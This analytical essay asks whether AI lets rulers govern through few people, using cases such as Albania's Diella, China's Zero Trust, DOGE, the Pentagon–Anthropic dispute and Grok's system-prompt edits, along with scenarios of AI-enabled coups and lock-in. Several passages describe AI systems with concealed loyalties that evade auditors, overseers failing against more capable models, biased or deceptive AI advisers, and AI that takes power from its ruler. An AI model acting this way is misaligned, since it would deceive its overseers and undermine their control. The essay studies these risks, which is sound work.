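Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so the cabinet that the president approved did not include Diella. Under the decree quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* (2025), Rama himself "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. He was therefore answerable for a system that AKSHI's staff ran, and that they understood far better than he did. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition lawmakers thought Diella would help the government hide corruption. A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to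 trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions. The government had published nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it.

Diella did take over some of officials' work. By January 2026 it was helping citizens apply for documents online, where they had once paid bribes to get papers and appointments, according to a New York Times article by Jakes, reprinted as *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. Jakes also cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited the AI minister with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that Diella had not yet begun to assess bids for contracts.

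Suppose Diella did score bids. Whoever chose how much each criterion counted could often choose the winner.

| | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 50 | 74 | 78 |
| Firm B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 74.5 |

An official could give the contract to Firm A by raising the weight from 60% to 70%, without altering either bid. The system's logs would be accurate, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. Rama could set the weights himself for one contract, but not for every road, school and hospital that Albania builds.

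In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). A court placed Karçanaj and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors have examined 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about €59 million. They allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated prices to benefit two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, and that the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the agency ran some tenders as state secrets, which would have made irregularities harder for outsiders to see.

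IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that the suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and nobody has accused AKSHI's staff of tampering with Diella. The case is therefore evidence about the people Rama entrusted with the system, and only indirectly about the system itself. It also shows a limit on what Diella could have done even without tampering. If a gang frightens away every rival firm, the software receives only one bid and correctly ranks it first.

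French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part of it. In November, Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, faced further charges of corruption and money laundering in the same investigation. Investigators suspect that companies linked to Agasi sent money to her brothers' businesses in return for information and support, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026). If they are right, an official who could have warned Rama about the agency was helping one of the men accused of corrupting it. The investigation was still open on November 10, and the allegations remain unproven.

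Diella has outlasted the arrests, so Rama did not depend on Karçanaj personally, but he still needs an agency to run the system. On November 17 he said that work on a new AI-assisted procurement system was ready to begin. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), which carries the speech, describes how Diella would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. But decisions "will remain human", and a specialised purchasing body, advised by the United Nations, will handle contracts for the ministries. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported the same day that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

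Rama also said that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. If his figures are right, Albania had removed much of its officials' discretion before Diella assessed any bids.

### China's software for catching corrupt officials

China's Communist Party wanted to find corrupt officials without relying on their colleagues to report them. Zero Trust, the anti-corruption software that Gunitsky mentions, was a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's disciplinary bodies. Stephen Chen described it in the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off for being too efficient?* (2019).

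Zero Trust could draw on more than 150 government databases. It compared the bank accounts, property and cars of officials and their relatives with records of land purchases, construction and demolition. If a county had paid for a new road, the software could check satellite images to see whether the road existed. It then estimated how likely a transaction was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities to suspicious ones.

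The software had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country. By February 2019, several local governments in Hunan province had switched the software off. A researcher on the project told Chen that officials there might not feel comfortable with the new technology.

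The obvious explanation for stopping is that the officials under surveillance could shut the software down, but there were also more respectable reasons. Officials questioned whether the software could legally access such sensitive data, and it gave poor explanations for why it had flagged someone. A disciplinary officer in Hunan said that his staff treated its results as a reference and checked each case themselves, since a machine could not telephone a suspect to ask for an explanation. This left the staff to decide whether to pursue an alert.

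Beijing could have ordered the counties to turn Zero Trust back on, or run it from the capital. Either option would have needed the cooperation of the departments that held the 150 databases. The leadership may also have been content to let the trial lapse. If the trial areas were typical, a national system would have caught roughly 870,000 officials in six or seven years, and a ruler cannot easily punish that many of the people who govern for him. He may also prefer to choose whom to investigate, and an impartial system would make that harder.

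The Party already disciplined officials through its anti-corruption commission, which had a large staff of human investigators and reported punishing 621,000 people in 2018. Xi Jinping could do without Zero Trust because he had lieutenants who did the same work and answered to him.

### A small team inside the US government

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) comes closest to a leader governing through a few loyalists using AI. Donald Trump created it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Elon Musk led it in practice until he left at the end of May. Trump wanted to cut spending and reduce the power of career officials. Around a hundred people, many of them young engineers from technology companies, entered the agencies and sought access to their payment, personnel and benefits systems.

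Within weeks, DOGE's staff had helped to dismantle the US Agency for International Development, which distributed most American foreign aid. The federal civilian workforce shrank by more than 200,000 people during 2025. DOGE was only one cause, since most of those who left retired or accepted an offer to resign, and agency heads had the legal power to dismiss staff. But a small team with the president's support and access to government computers overcame resistance that had defeated earlier attempts to shrink the government.

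DOGE did much worse at deciding what to cut. Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion, but DOGE's website claimed only about $214 billion by October 2025, and some of its entries were badly wrong. One early entry valued a cancelled immigration contract at $8 billion when it was worth $8 million.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes software, written by the engineer Sahil Lavingia, that used an AI model to identify contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The software gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model often judged a contract without most of its text. It also misread some contracts worth about $35,000 as worth $34 million. The software marked more than 2,000 contracts as unnecessary. Lavingia admitted it made mistakes and said nobody should simply follow its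 recommendations. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any.

Musk also misunderstood some of the data he could access. He announced that the Social Security records listed millions of people over 100, some of them supposedly 150 years old, and suggested that many were receiving pensions. An experienced clerk could have quickly told him what the agency's auditors had explained in 2023, that the records lacked dates of death for many people who had died long ago and that almost none of them were receiving payments.

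In February 2025, the administration dismissed around 300 people at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, and cancelled most of the dismissals within days. Some of the staff had already lost their government email accounts, so managers struggled to reach them. That month, 21 of the technologists whom DOGE had inherited from an earlier White House office resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems.

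DOGE is good evidence that a few loyalists can stop a large organisation from doing things, but much weaker evidence that they can run one, since its members seldom tried. A ruler who only wanted to break a ministry that opposed him might need only a team like this, but one who wanted the ministry to keep paying pensions would still have needed people who knew its records. The AI tools of early 2025 were also far less capable than today's. A current model could read a whole contract. It would probably not have mistaken missing death dates for fraud if given the auditors' report, but someone would still have to know that the report existed.

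In November 2025 the government's personnel director told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. The agencies it had entered still employed more than two million people.

### The Pentagon and a supplier with conditions

In July 2025 the US military gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's Claude models went into use on classified networks. Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The military wanted an AI model it could use for any lawful purpose, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

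In February 2026, before the talks failed, the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply the model on the government's terms. It also threatened to declare the company a *supply-chain risk*, which would shut it out of defence work. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon was treating Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it. But a ruler could consistently see a capable general as both essential and dangerous, as in the models of loyalty and competence.

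The Pentagon carried out the second threat. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military and some other agencies six months to do so, which is one sign of how much they relied on Claude.

A company that supplies AI to a military can refuse to sell, or sell only on conditions. It can also train the model to decline certain tasks, and that training stays with the model wherever it runs. If the company keeps access after delivery, it can alter the model or switch it off. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might do this during a war if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Wired reported in March 2026 that an Anthropic executive had told the court the company could not shut down or change a model inside the military's systems, and that any update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider.

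On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This ability gives a supplier power over a state even if the supplier never uses it, because the state has to plan for the possibility. Inspecting the model would not fully remove the doubt, because auditors often miss hidden loyalties.

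The same reasoning applies to any company that trains models. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI as its talks with Anthropic collapsed. In Emerson's terms, having an alternative made it less dependent on Anthropic, but it was still as dependent on suppliers in general, since OpenAI can shape its models too. A state could avoid this dependence only by training its own models, which would give the same influence to the government engineers who trained them.

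The government may have acted mainly to punish a critic, in which case its security argument is weaker evidence of how much it feared Anthropic's control over Claude. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case decided in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

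An autocrat could have seized the company without arguing any of this in court, but he would then have had to ask frightened or resentful engineers whether the model would obey him.

### Who could edit Grok

Musk wanted xAI's chatbot, Grok, to be a truth-seeking alternative to rival models, which he considered politically biased. Much of its behaviour on his social network, X, depended on a *system prompt*, written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. xAI's staff wrote and edited these instructions, so one employee with the right access could, within minutes, change the answers Grok gave to millions of people.

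In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company had removed it. By this account, the employee apparently meant to help, not to betray the company, but he embarrassed Musk, who had promised a chatbot that did not censor.

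A more serious incident followed on May 14, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, bypassing its review process. It never named the person. Musk himself had promoted similar claims about South Africa, so some observers doubted that the change had gone against his wishes.

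If xAI's explanation is true, one employee overrode the owner's instructions across a whole platform without needing help. If it is false, the owner or his managers shifted the blame to an unnamed subordinate, as a ruler might blame a minister for an unpopular order. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and a ruler might be able to find out only by asking the people who kept the access logs.

Users caught the May change within hours because it was so crude. An instruction for Grok to describe one politician slightly more favorably, only when someone asked about a particular scandal, could have gone unnoticed for much longer. In a ruler's police system, a similar instruction might lower the risk scores of one general's officers.

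xAI responded by publishing its prompts, requiring a review before any employee could change them, and creating a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The review and the monitoring reduce what any one employee can do, but they require more people whom the owner has to trust. They also did not prevent the next failure. In July, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks for about 16 hours. This time xAI blamed an update to the surrounding code, which had brought back old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people.

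A ruler could go further than xAI and make his systems reject any new instruction that lacks his personal digital signature. One signature could cover every copy of a model, so this need not take much of his time. He would still have to foresee how each instruction would change the system's behavior, and neither the July instructions nor the line added in February would have looked disloyal to xAI's owner.

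## Scenarios in which a ruler needs few people or none

A ruler whose AI systems accept only his signed instructions still needs people to do whatever the systems cannot. Several writers have asked what would happen if AI could do everything those people do. Their scenarios involve AI more capable than any that exists, so they can show what would follow from such AI but not whether anyone will build it.

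### From expert AI to a ruler without allies

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a detailed version of the argument. They meant it as a warning, and they recommend safeguards. In outline:

1. AI surpasses the best human experts in the work that wins and keeps power, including strategy, public administration, weapons research and soldiering.
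2. Someone makes these systems loyal to one person.
3. The systems replace soldiers, officials and engineers, so the ruler no longer needs those people to cooperate.
4. He then replaces his closest allies, because he no longer needs them either.

The third step would remove the need to convince staff that what they are doing is at least acceptable, which restrains anyone who runs a large undertaking. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that a leader who wants to escape legal limits today is restricted in how openly he can grab power, because he needs an ideology that supporters can rally behind, which AI staff would not require.

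According to the report, AI systems may not obey leaders by default, since there will probably be pressure for them to follow the law, but that pressure might fail. For example, a head of state might insist that robot soldiers obey him as commander-in-chief. If developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, without specifying which comes first, the robots may follow some of his illegal orders. In a war or other emergency, people would have less time to notice that this priority was missing.

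The argument also does not require the ruler's AI to be trustworthy. Systems with hidden aims might help him take power and later take it from him. The first three steps would happen as before, but the fourth would leave him without human allies and at the mercy of the systems.

That fourth step shows that a ruler could discard his allies, but they might stop him first. A general who expects robots to replace him has a reason to block them, or to move against the ruler while he still commands soldiers. The ruler can promise to keep him, but no court will enforce the promise. The argument is therefore strongest if automation happens too fast for the allies to react, or if each ally believes that only the others will be discarded.

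### Which premises have moved since 2025

AI has made the most progress on the premise about expertise. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that AI would need abilities far beyond those of existing systems. By 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, and nine Claude agents had beaten two human researchers at a problem in AI oversight. Software can check the results of such work, but not most political judgements. AI is starting to play a part in those too. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) argues that existing AI systems are already beginning to influence whether states go to war.

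The premise about loyalty has become more plausible in one respect, because it is now easier to train a concealed loyalty into an AI system. In 2025, Forethought judged that the deception developers could train into AI was basic and easy to discover. By 2026, Lamerton and Roger had trained models with concealed loyalties that auditors usually missed. Such training helps a ruler who controls it and endangers one who does not. But the premise has become less plausible in that a ruler who wants a model that openly obeys him may have trouble buying one, since Anthropic would not drop its conditions even for the Pentagon.

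Progress in replacing staff has been uneven. AI has taken over much of programmers' work and some of managers' work, but DOGE found it much easier to stop government programmes than to run them. Albania's prime minister says that humans will still make decisions on contracts. No government has yet handed its army or police to machines, so there is no evidence about whether a ruler who did so would discard his allies.

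Forethought also worried that a few people would have far better AI than everyone else, partly because rising costs would reduce the number of leading developers. The spread of open models eases this concern somewhat. If the founder of Polsia can run his company on a free Chinese model, a ruler's opponents can use one too. Hadshar lists wide access to good models among the forces that might keep power dispersed. However, developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a ruler with access to those models could still have a large advantage.

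### States that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a state could come to need far fewer people without anyone plotting a coup. Governments have had to treat their citizens tolerably because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its administration and policing, any state could be in that position.

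Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had seized power eventually handed it back after widespread discontent. They had the weapons, but the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He suggests that a regime might use sufficiently capable AI to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

Governments can have ordinary motives for automating the state. They fear falling behind their rivals, and AI administrators can work around the clock and apply a new rule almost at once. If someone can control them, AI officials also do not build their own power bases, take bribes or challenge authority on grounds of conscience. This would appeal to a ruler because those are the main things he fears or dislikes in his lieutenants.

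A ruler who replaces officials with AI might not gain the power they lost. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Any human review of the answers may depend on still more AI. Suppose a system drafts 300 decrees a week and the ruler has time to rewrite three. He is legally the author of all 300 but has shaped only 1% of them, even though no minister has taken his power.

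This scenario supports the claim that rulers will need far fewer people better than the claim that they will need none. A state that replaces its taxpayers and clerks with AI systems can still depend on the few people who control those systems.

### Orders that outlast the ruler

Human institutions tend to drift from their founders' intentions as members die and successors reinterpret the rules. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could prevent this drift. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls their work the best extended discussion of the subject.

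1. Computers can store an exact description of someone's aims, or a complete AI system that understands them, and correct any errors that creep in.
2. When a case arises that the founder did not foresee, the institution can run the stored system and ask for its judgement.
3. Other systems can compare working copies with the original and replace any that have changed.

Copying makes the storage very reliable. Suppose each of three copies has a one in a thousand chance each year of going wrong at a given point. If the institution compares them every year and accepts the version on which two agree, the chance of losing the correct version there is about three in a million a year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such institutions could pursue a fixed set of aims for millions and possibly trillions of years, provided that AI can serve those aims faithfully and no outside force intervenes.

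*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A ruler could not do this with a human bodyguard whose loyalty had begun to fade. However, if the saved model has a hidden loyalty to the engineer who trained it, each fresh copy will have it too.

Keeping AI systems loyal is harder when they help to build their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could guarantee that its AI would not help it to trample on other countries. Such a guarantee is of little value if the system can help to develop a successor without the same limits. Developers already struggle to steer AI behaviour reliably, and making it persist over many generations would presumably be harder. A ruler who wanted permanent loyalty would face the same difficulty.

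He would also have to give up some ability to correct his systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that many people consider the ability to change an AI system's goals necessary for preventing accidents, whereas a permanent guarantee would involve suppressing that ability. If the ruler can rewrite his guards' aims, so can someone who steals his credentials, but if nobody can rewrite them, he has to live with every mistake in the original instructions. For example, guards told to keep all armed men out of the palace might also keep out troops coming to rescue him.

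### Attention, understanding, sleep and information

Sceptics reply that one person cannot rule such a state alone. Their objections concern his limited attention and understanding, his body, and his sources of information. Defenders of the scenarios answer each objection, but some answers are better than others.

AI overseers can deal with much of the attention problem by reading everything and passing on only what matters, although in experiments they often failed against much more capable systems. The ruler could support them with fixed rules that simple software can enforce without judgement, such as requiring his personal approval to move more than 500 troops. But a plotter who knew that rule would move 499, and the ruler would need the overseers' judgement to notice.

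AI advisers could help a ruler understand what he is deciding. Forethought suggests that a head of state might ask one for a technical opinion on whether his military's AI systems were loyal to him. But a clear explanation can still be misleading. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, a council that directs American AI development runs on systems from a company called Apex. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is dropped. The prediction is easy to understand, but Apex's systems subtly favour Apex, and less advanced models cannot detect this bias.

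Even if a ruler does not understand an AI adviser, he can judge it by its record. He could ask it every week for a hundred forecasts, such as next month's grain price in each province, and count how many come true. This would expose an incompetent adviser within weeks, but not a disloyal one that gave accurate forecasts until it had a reason to lie.

A ruler's sleep is the easiest bodily limit to handle. He might leave standing instructions for the guards to hold the palace overnight and wake him before they fire on anyone. Illness is harder, because somebody has to decide when he can no longer rule. In Tunisia in 1987, the prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had a group of doctors declare President Habib Bourguiba unfit for office and took his place. If an AI system makes the diagnosis, whoever can influence that system can remove the ruler, but if no person or system can declare him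 unfit, his machines may keep carrying out his orders after he develops dementia.

His death raises similar difficulties. A rule that gave his son control after a week without word from him would give the son a reason to kill or imprison him. Naming no heir would avoid that danger, but after his death his systems would either have nobody to obey or keep enforcing his orders indefinitely. AI does have one advantage over human supporters, who have less reason to protect a dying ruler because he will soon be unable to reward them. A system that expects no reward would not have that reason to desert him.

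The objection about information is the hardest to answer. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI can mislead autocrats about their own countries. An autocrat might hope to use it to learn whether people like his policies without risking open debate or elections, but the data and software may be biased. In a democracy, a group harmed by a biased algorithm can protest and has some chance of redress. Autocracies probably have at least as much bias, and much of it may be invisible to their leaders.

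Suppose police software sends most patrols to one district. The patrols find more offences there than elsewhere, and the software treats this as confirmation and sends even more. Residents of other districts may know that crime is worse where they live, but they are afraid to criticise the police, so the software's predictions still appear accurate to the ruler.

Censorship can create another blind spot. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts describes Eddie Yang's argument that if people avoid sensitive subjects, the AI that monitors them has few examples of dissent to learn from. When a crisis comes and people start speaking openly, it may not recognise what they are saying. Restrictions on an AI system can also disrupt unrelated work. Jennifer Pan, also interviewed, was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a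 visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong. DeepSeek deleted the whole exchange, including the ticket prices.

The usual safeguard against bad advice is to consult rival AI advisers from several companies, which helps if one of them is lying or badly designed. But if they were all trained on the same censored newspapers, they may agree that a province is calm, and their agreement will make the ruler more confident than he should be.

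Better measurements could fill some of the gap in a ruler's information. A frightened farmer may praise the harvest, but satellite images of his fields will show whether the crop failed. Roberts thinks AI could also reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance, since a government would rely less on informants with their own motives. It is much harder to measure whether soldiers will obey an order they have never received, and the ruler may not want to hear the answer. If he replaces any adviser that brings bad news, he will end up with ones that flatter him.

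### The only adviser

A ruler who tires of comparing advisers may settle on one AI adviser, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks could be fatal. In an interview with Spotmedia, he observes that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier was overthrown by a democratic revolution. The danger came from subordinates, who might overthrow the ruler or turn him into a puppet. An AI adviser with too much power could do the same, and in a highly centralised state it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

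Sejanus is an example of how an adviser can gain such power. He commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor Tiberius's bodyguard. After Tiberius withdrew to Capri, Sejanus controlled much of the news that reached him. In AD 31, Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and had Sejanus executed. When Tiberius died six years later, Macro was rumoured to have had him smothered.

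The emperor Tiberius could remove Sejanus, the commander of his Guard, because he could send a secret message to Macro, whom the Guard would obey. A ruler with a single AI adviser might have neither a private channel nor a substitute his forces would obey. All his news would come through the system, and so would his order to replace it. He could keep a second system in reserve, but he would have to trust it as Tiberius trusted Macro.

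According to SuperSummary's summary of *Nexus* (2024), Harari thinks dictators are likely to be "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". His argument applies most directly to an AI system that seeks power, and the ruler's system may not. But even a system that doesn't seek power can isolate the ruler if someone else controls it. The subordinate with too much power would then be the engineer who decides what the system leaves out of its advice.

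In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that machine loyalty is, in human terms, "no loyalty at all", because a state can neither punish a machine nor inspire it. He expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave them with many redundant and discontented citizens.

A ruler could reasonably reply to Veitch that he needs obedience, not loyalty, and that a system with no ambitions does not need to be deterred by punishment. This is a good answer as long as the designers can predict the system's behaviour about as well as a locksmith can predict a lock's. Veitch's argument is stronger for the systems he is writing about, which are autonomous and develop in unpredictable ways. A ruler can sometimes frighten a wavering general into waiting another year, but he has no comparable way to gain time if the AI that commands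 his guards begins to go wrong.

A ruler's discontented citizens would threaten him less if machines did the policing, since Lian's argument about enforcement depends on human enforcers. Human lieutenants are dangerous because they have their own aims, have more information than the ruler and can act on it. Replacing them with AI may remove the separate aims, but the AI is likely to have more information than any minister and to be able to do more. Most of the problem disappears if the designers get the AI's aims right. If they get them slightly wrong, the problem gets worse, because the ruler has dismissed the people who might have helped him against the AI. He also cannot easily tell which has happened, since he would still have to trust whoever checked the system.

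### A circle of three, ten or fifty

A ruler who cannot trust AI alone may keep a few people with the power to stop or redirect it. The following example is only an illustration. Suppose each of these keyholders has a 5% chance of defecting over some period, that their decisions are independent, and that a single defection is enough to bring the ruler down. With n keyholders, his risk is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

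| Keyholders | Ruler's risk | Share of the state's systems each controls, if divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 2% |

A smaller circle of lieutenants is safer for the ruler because it contains fewer possible traitors. The ruler can also pay each lieutenant more and spend more time watching them.

But each of the three is much more powerful than any of the fifty. A keyholder who controls a third of the state's systems can demand more for staying loyal, is more useful to a rival, and may be almost impossible to replace. Each keyholder might therefore become more likely to defect as the circle shrinks. If each of ten keyholders has a 5% chance of defecting, cutting the circle to three makes the ruler safer only if each one's chance stays below about 16%. If it rose to 20%, the chance that at least one of the three defects would be 49%, which is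 higher than with ten.

The ruler can reduce this risk by dividing the keys so that no one person can use them alone. If two of the three keyholders must defect to bring him down, his risk falls from 14% to 0.7%. This protection depends heavily on the keyholders acting independently. If there is also a 2% chance that all three plot together, his risk rises to 2.7%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the shared plot. Keeping the keyholders apart would help, but three people who run a state together have to talk. Any two of them can also paralyse the ruler without deposing him by refusing to use their keys.

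Independence is a doubtful assumption for larger groups too. Davidson told Filan that he finds Naunihal Singh's theory of military coups fairly convincing. Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side, so each watches closely what the others seem likely to do. One disloyal colonel among fifty will usually achieve nothing, so the 92% in the table is far too high for an ordinary army. But if the other 49 come to believe that he will win, they may all change sides together. The assumption that one traitor is enough is more realistic for the holder of a master password than for a regimental commander.

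The same distinction affects whether a ruler should prefer people or copies of an AI model. Suppose he fills ten posts with copies of one model that has a 5% chance of being disloyal. The chance that he has any disloyal subordinate is 5%, compared with 40% for ten people who each independently have a 5% chance of defecting. If one traitor could destroy him, the copies are much safer. But if the model is disloyal, all ten copies are. The chance that all ten people would betray him is about one in ten trillion, so he could nearly always count on some of them to resist the others.
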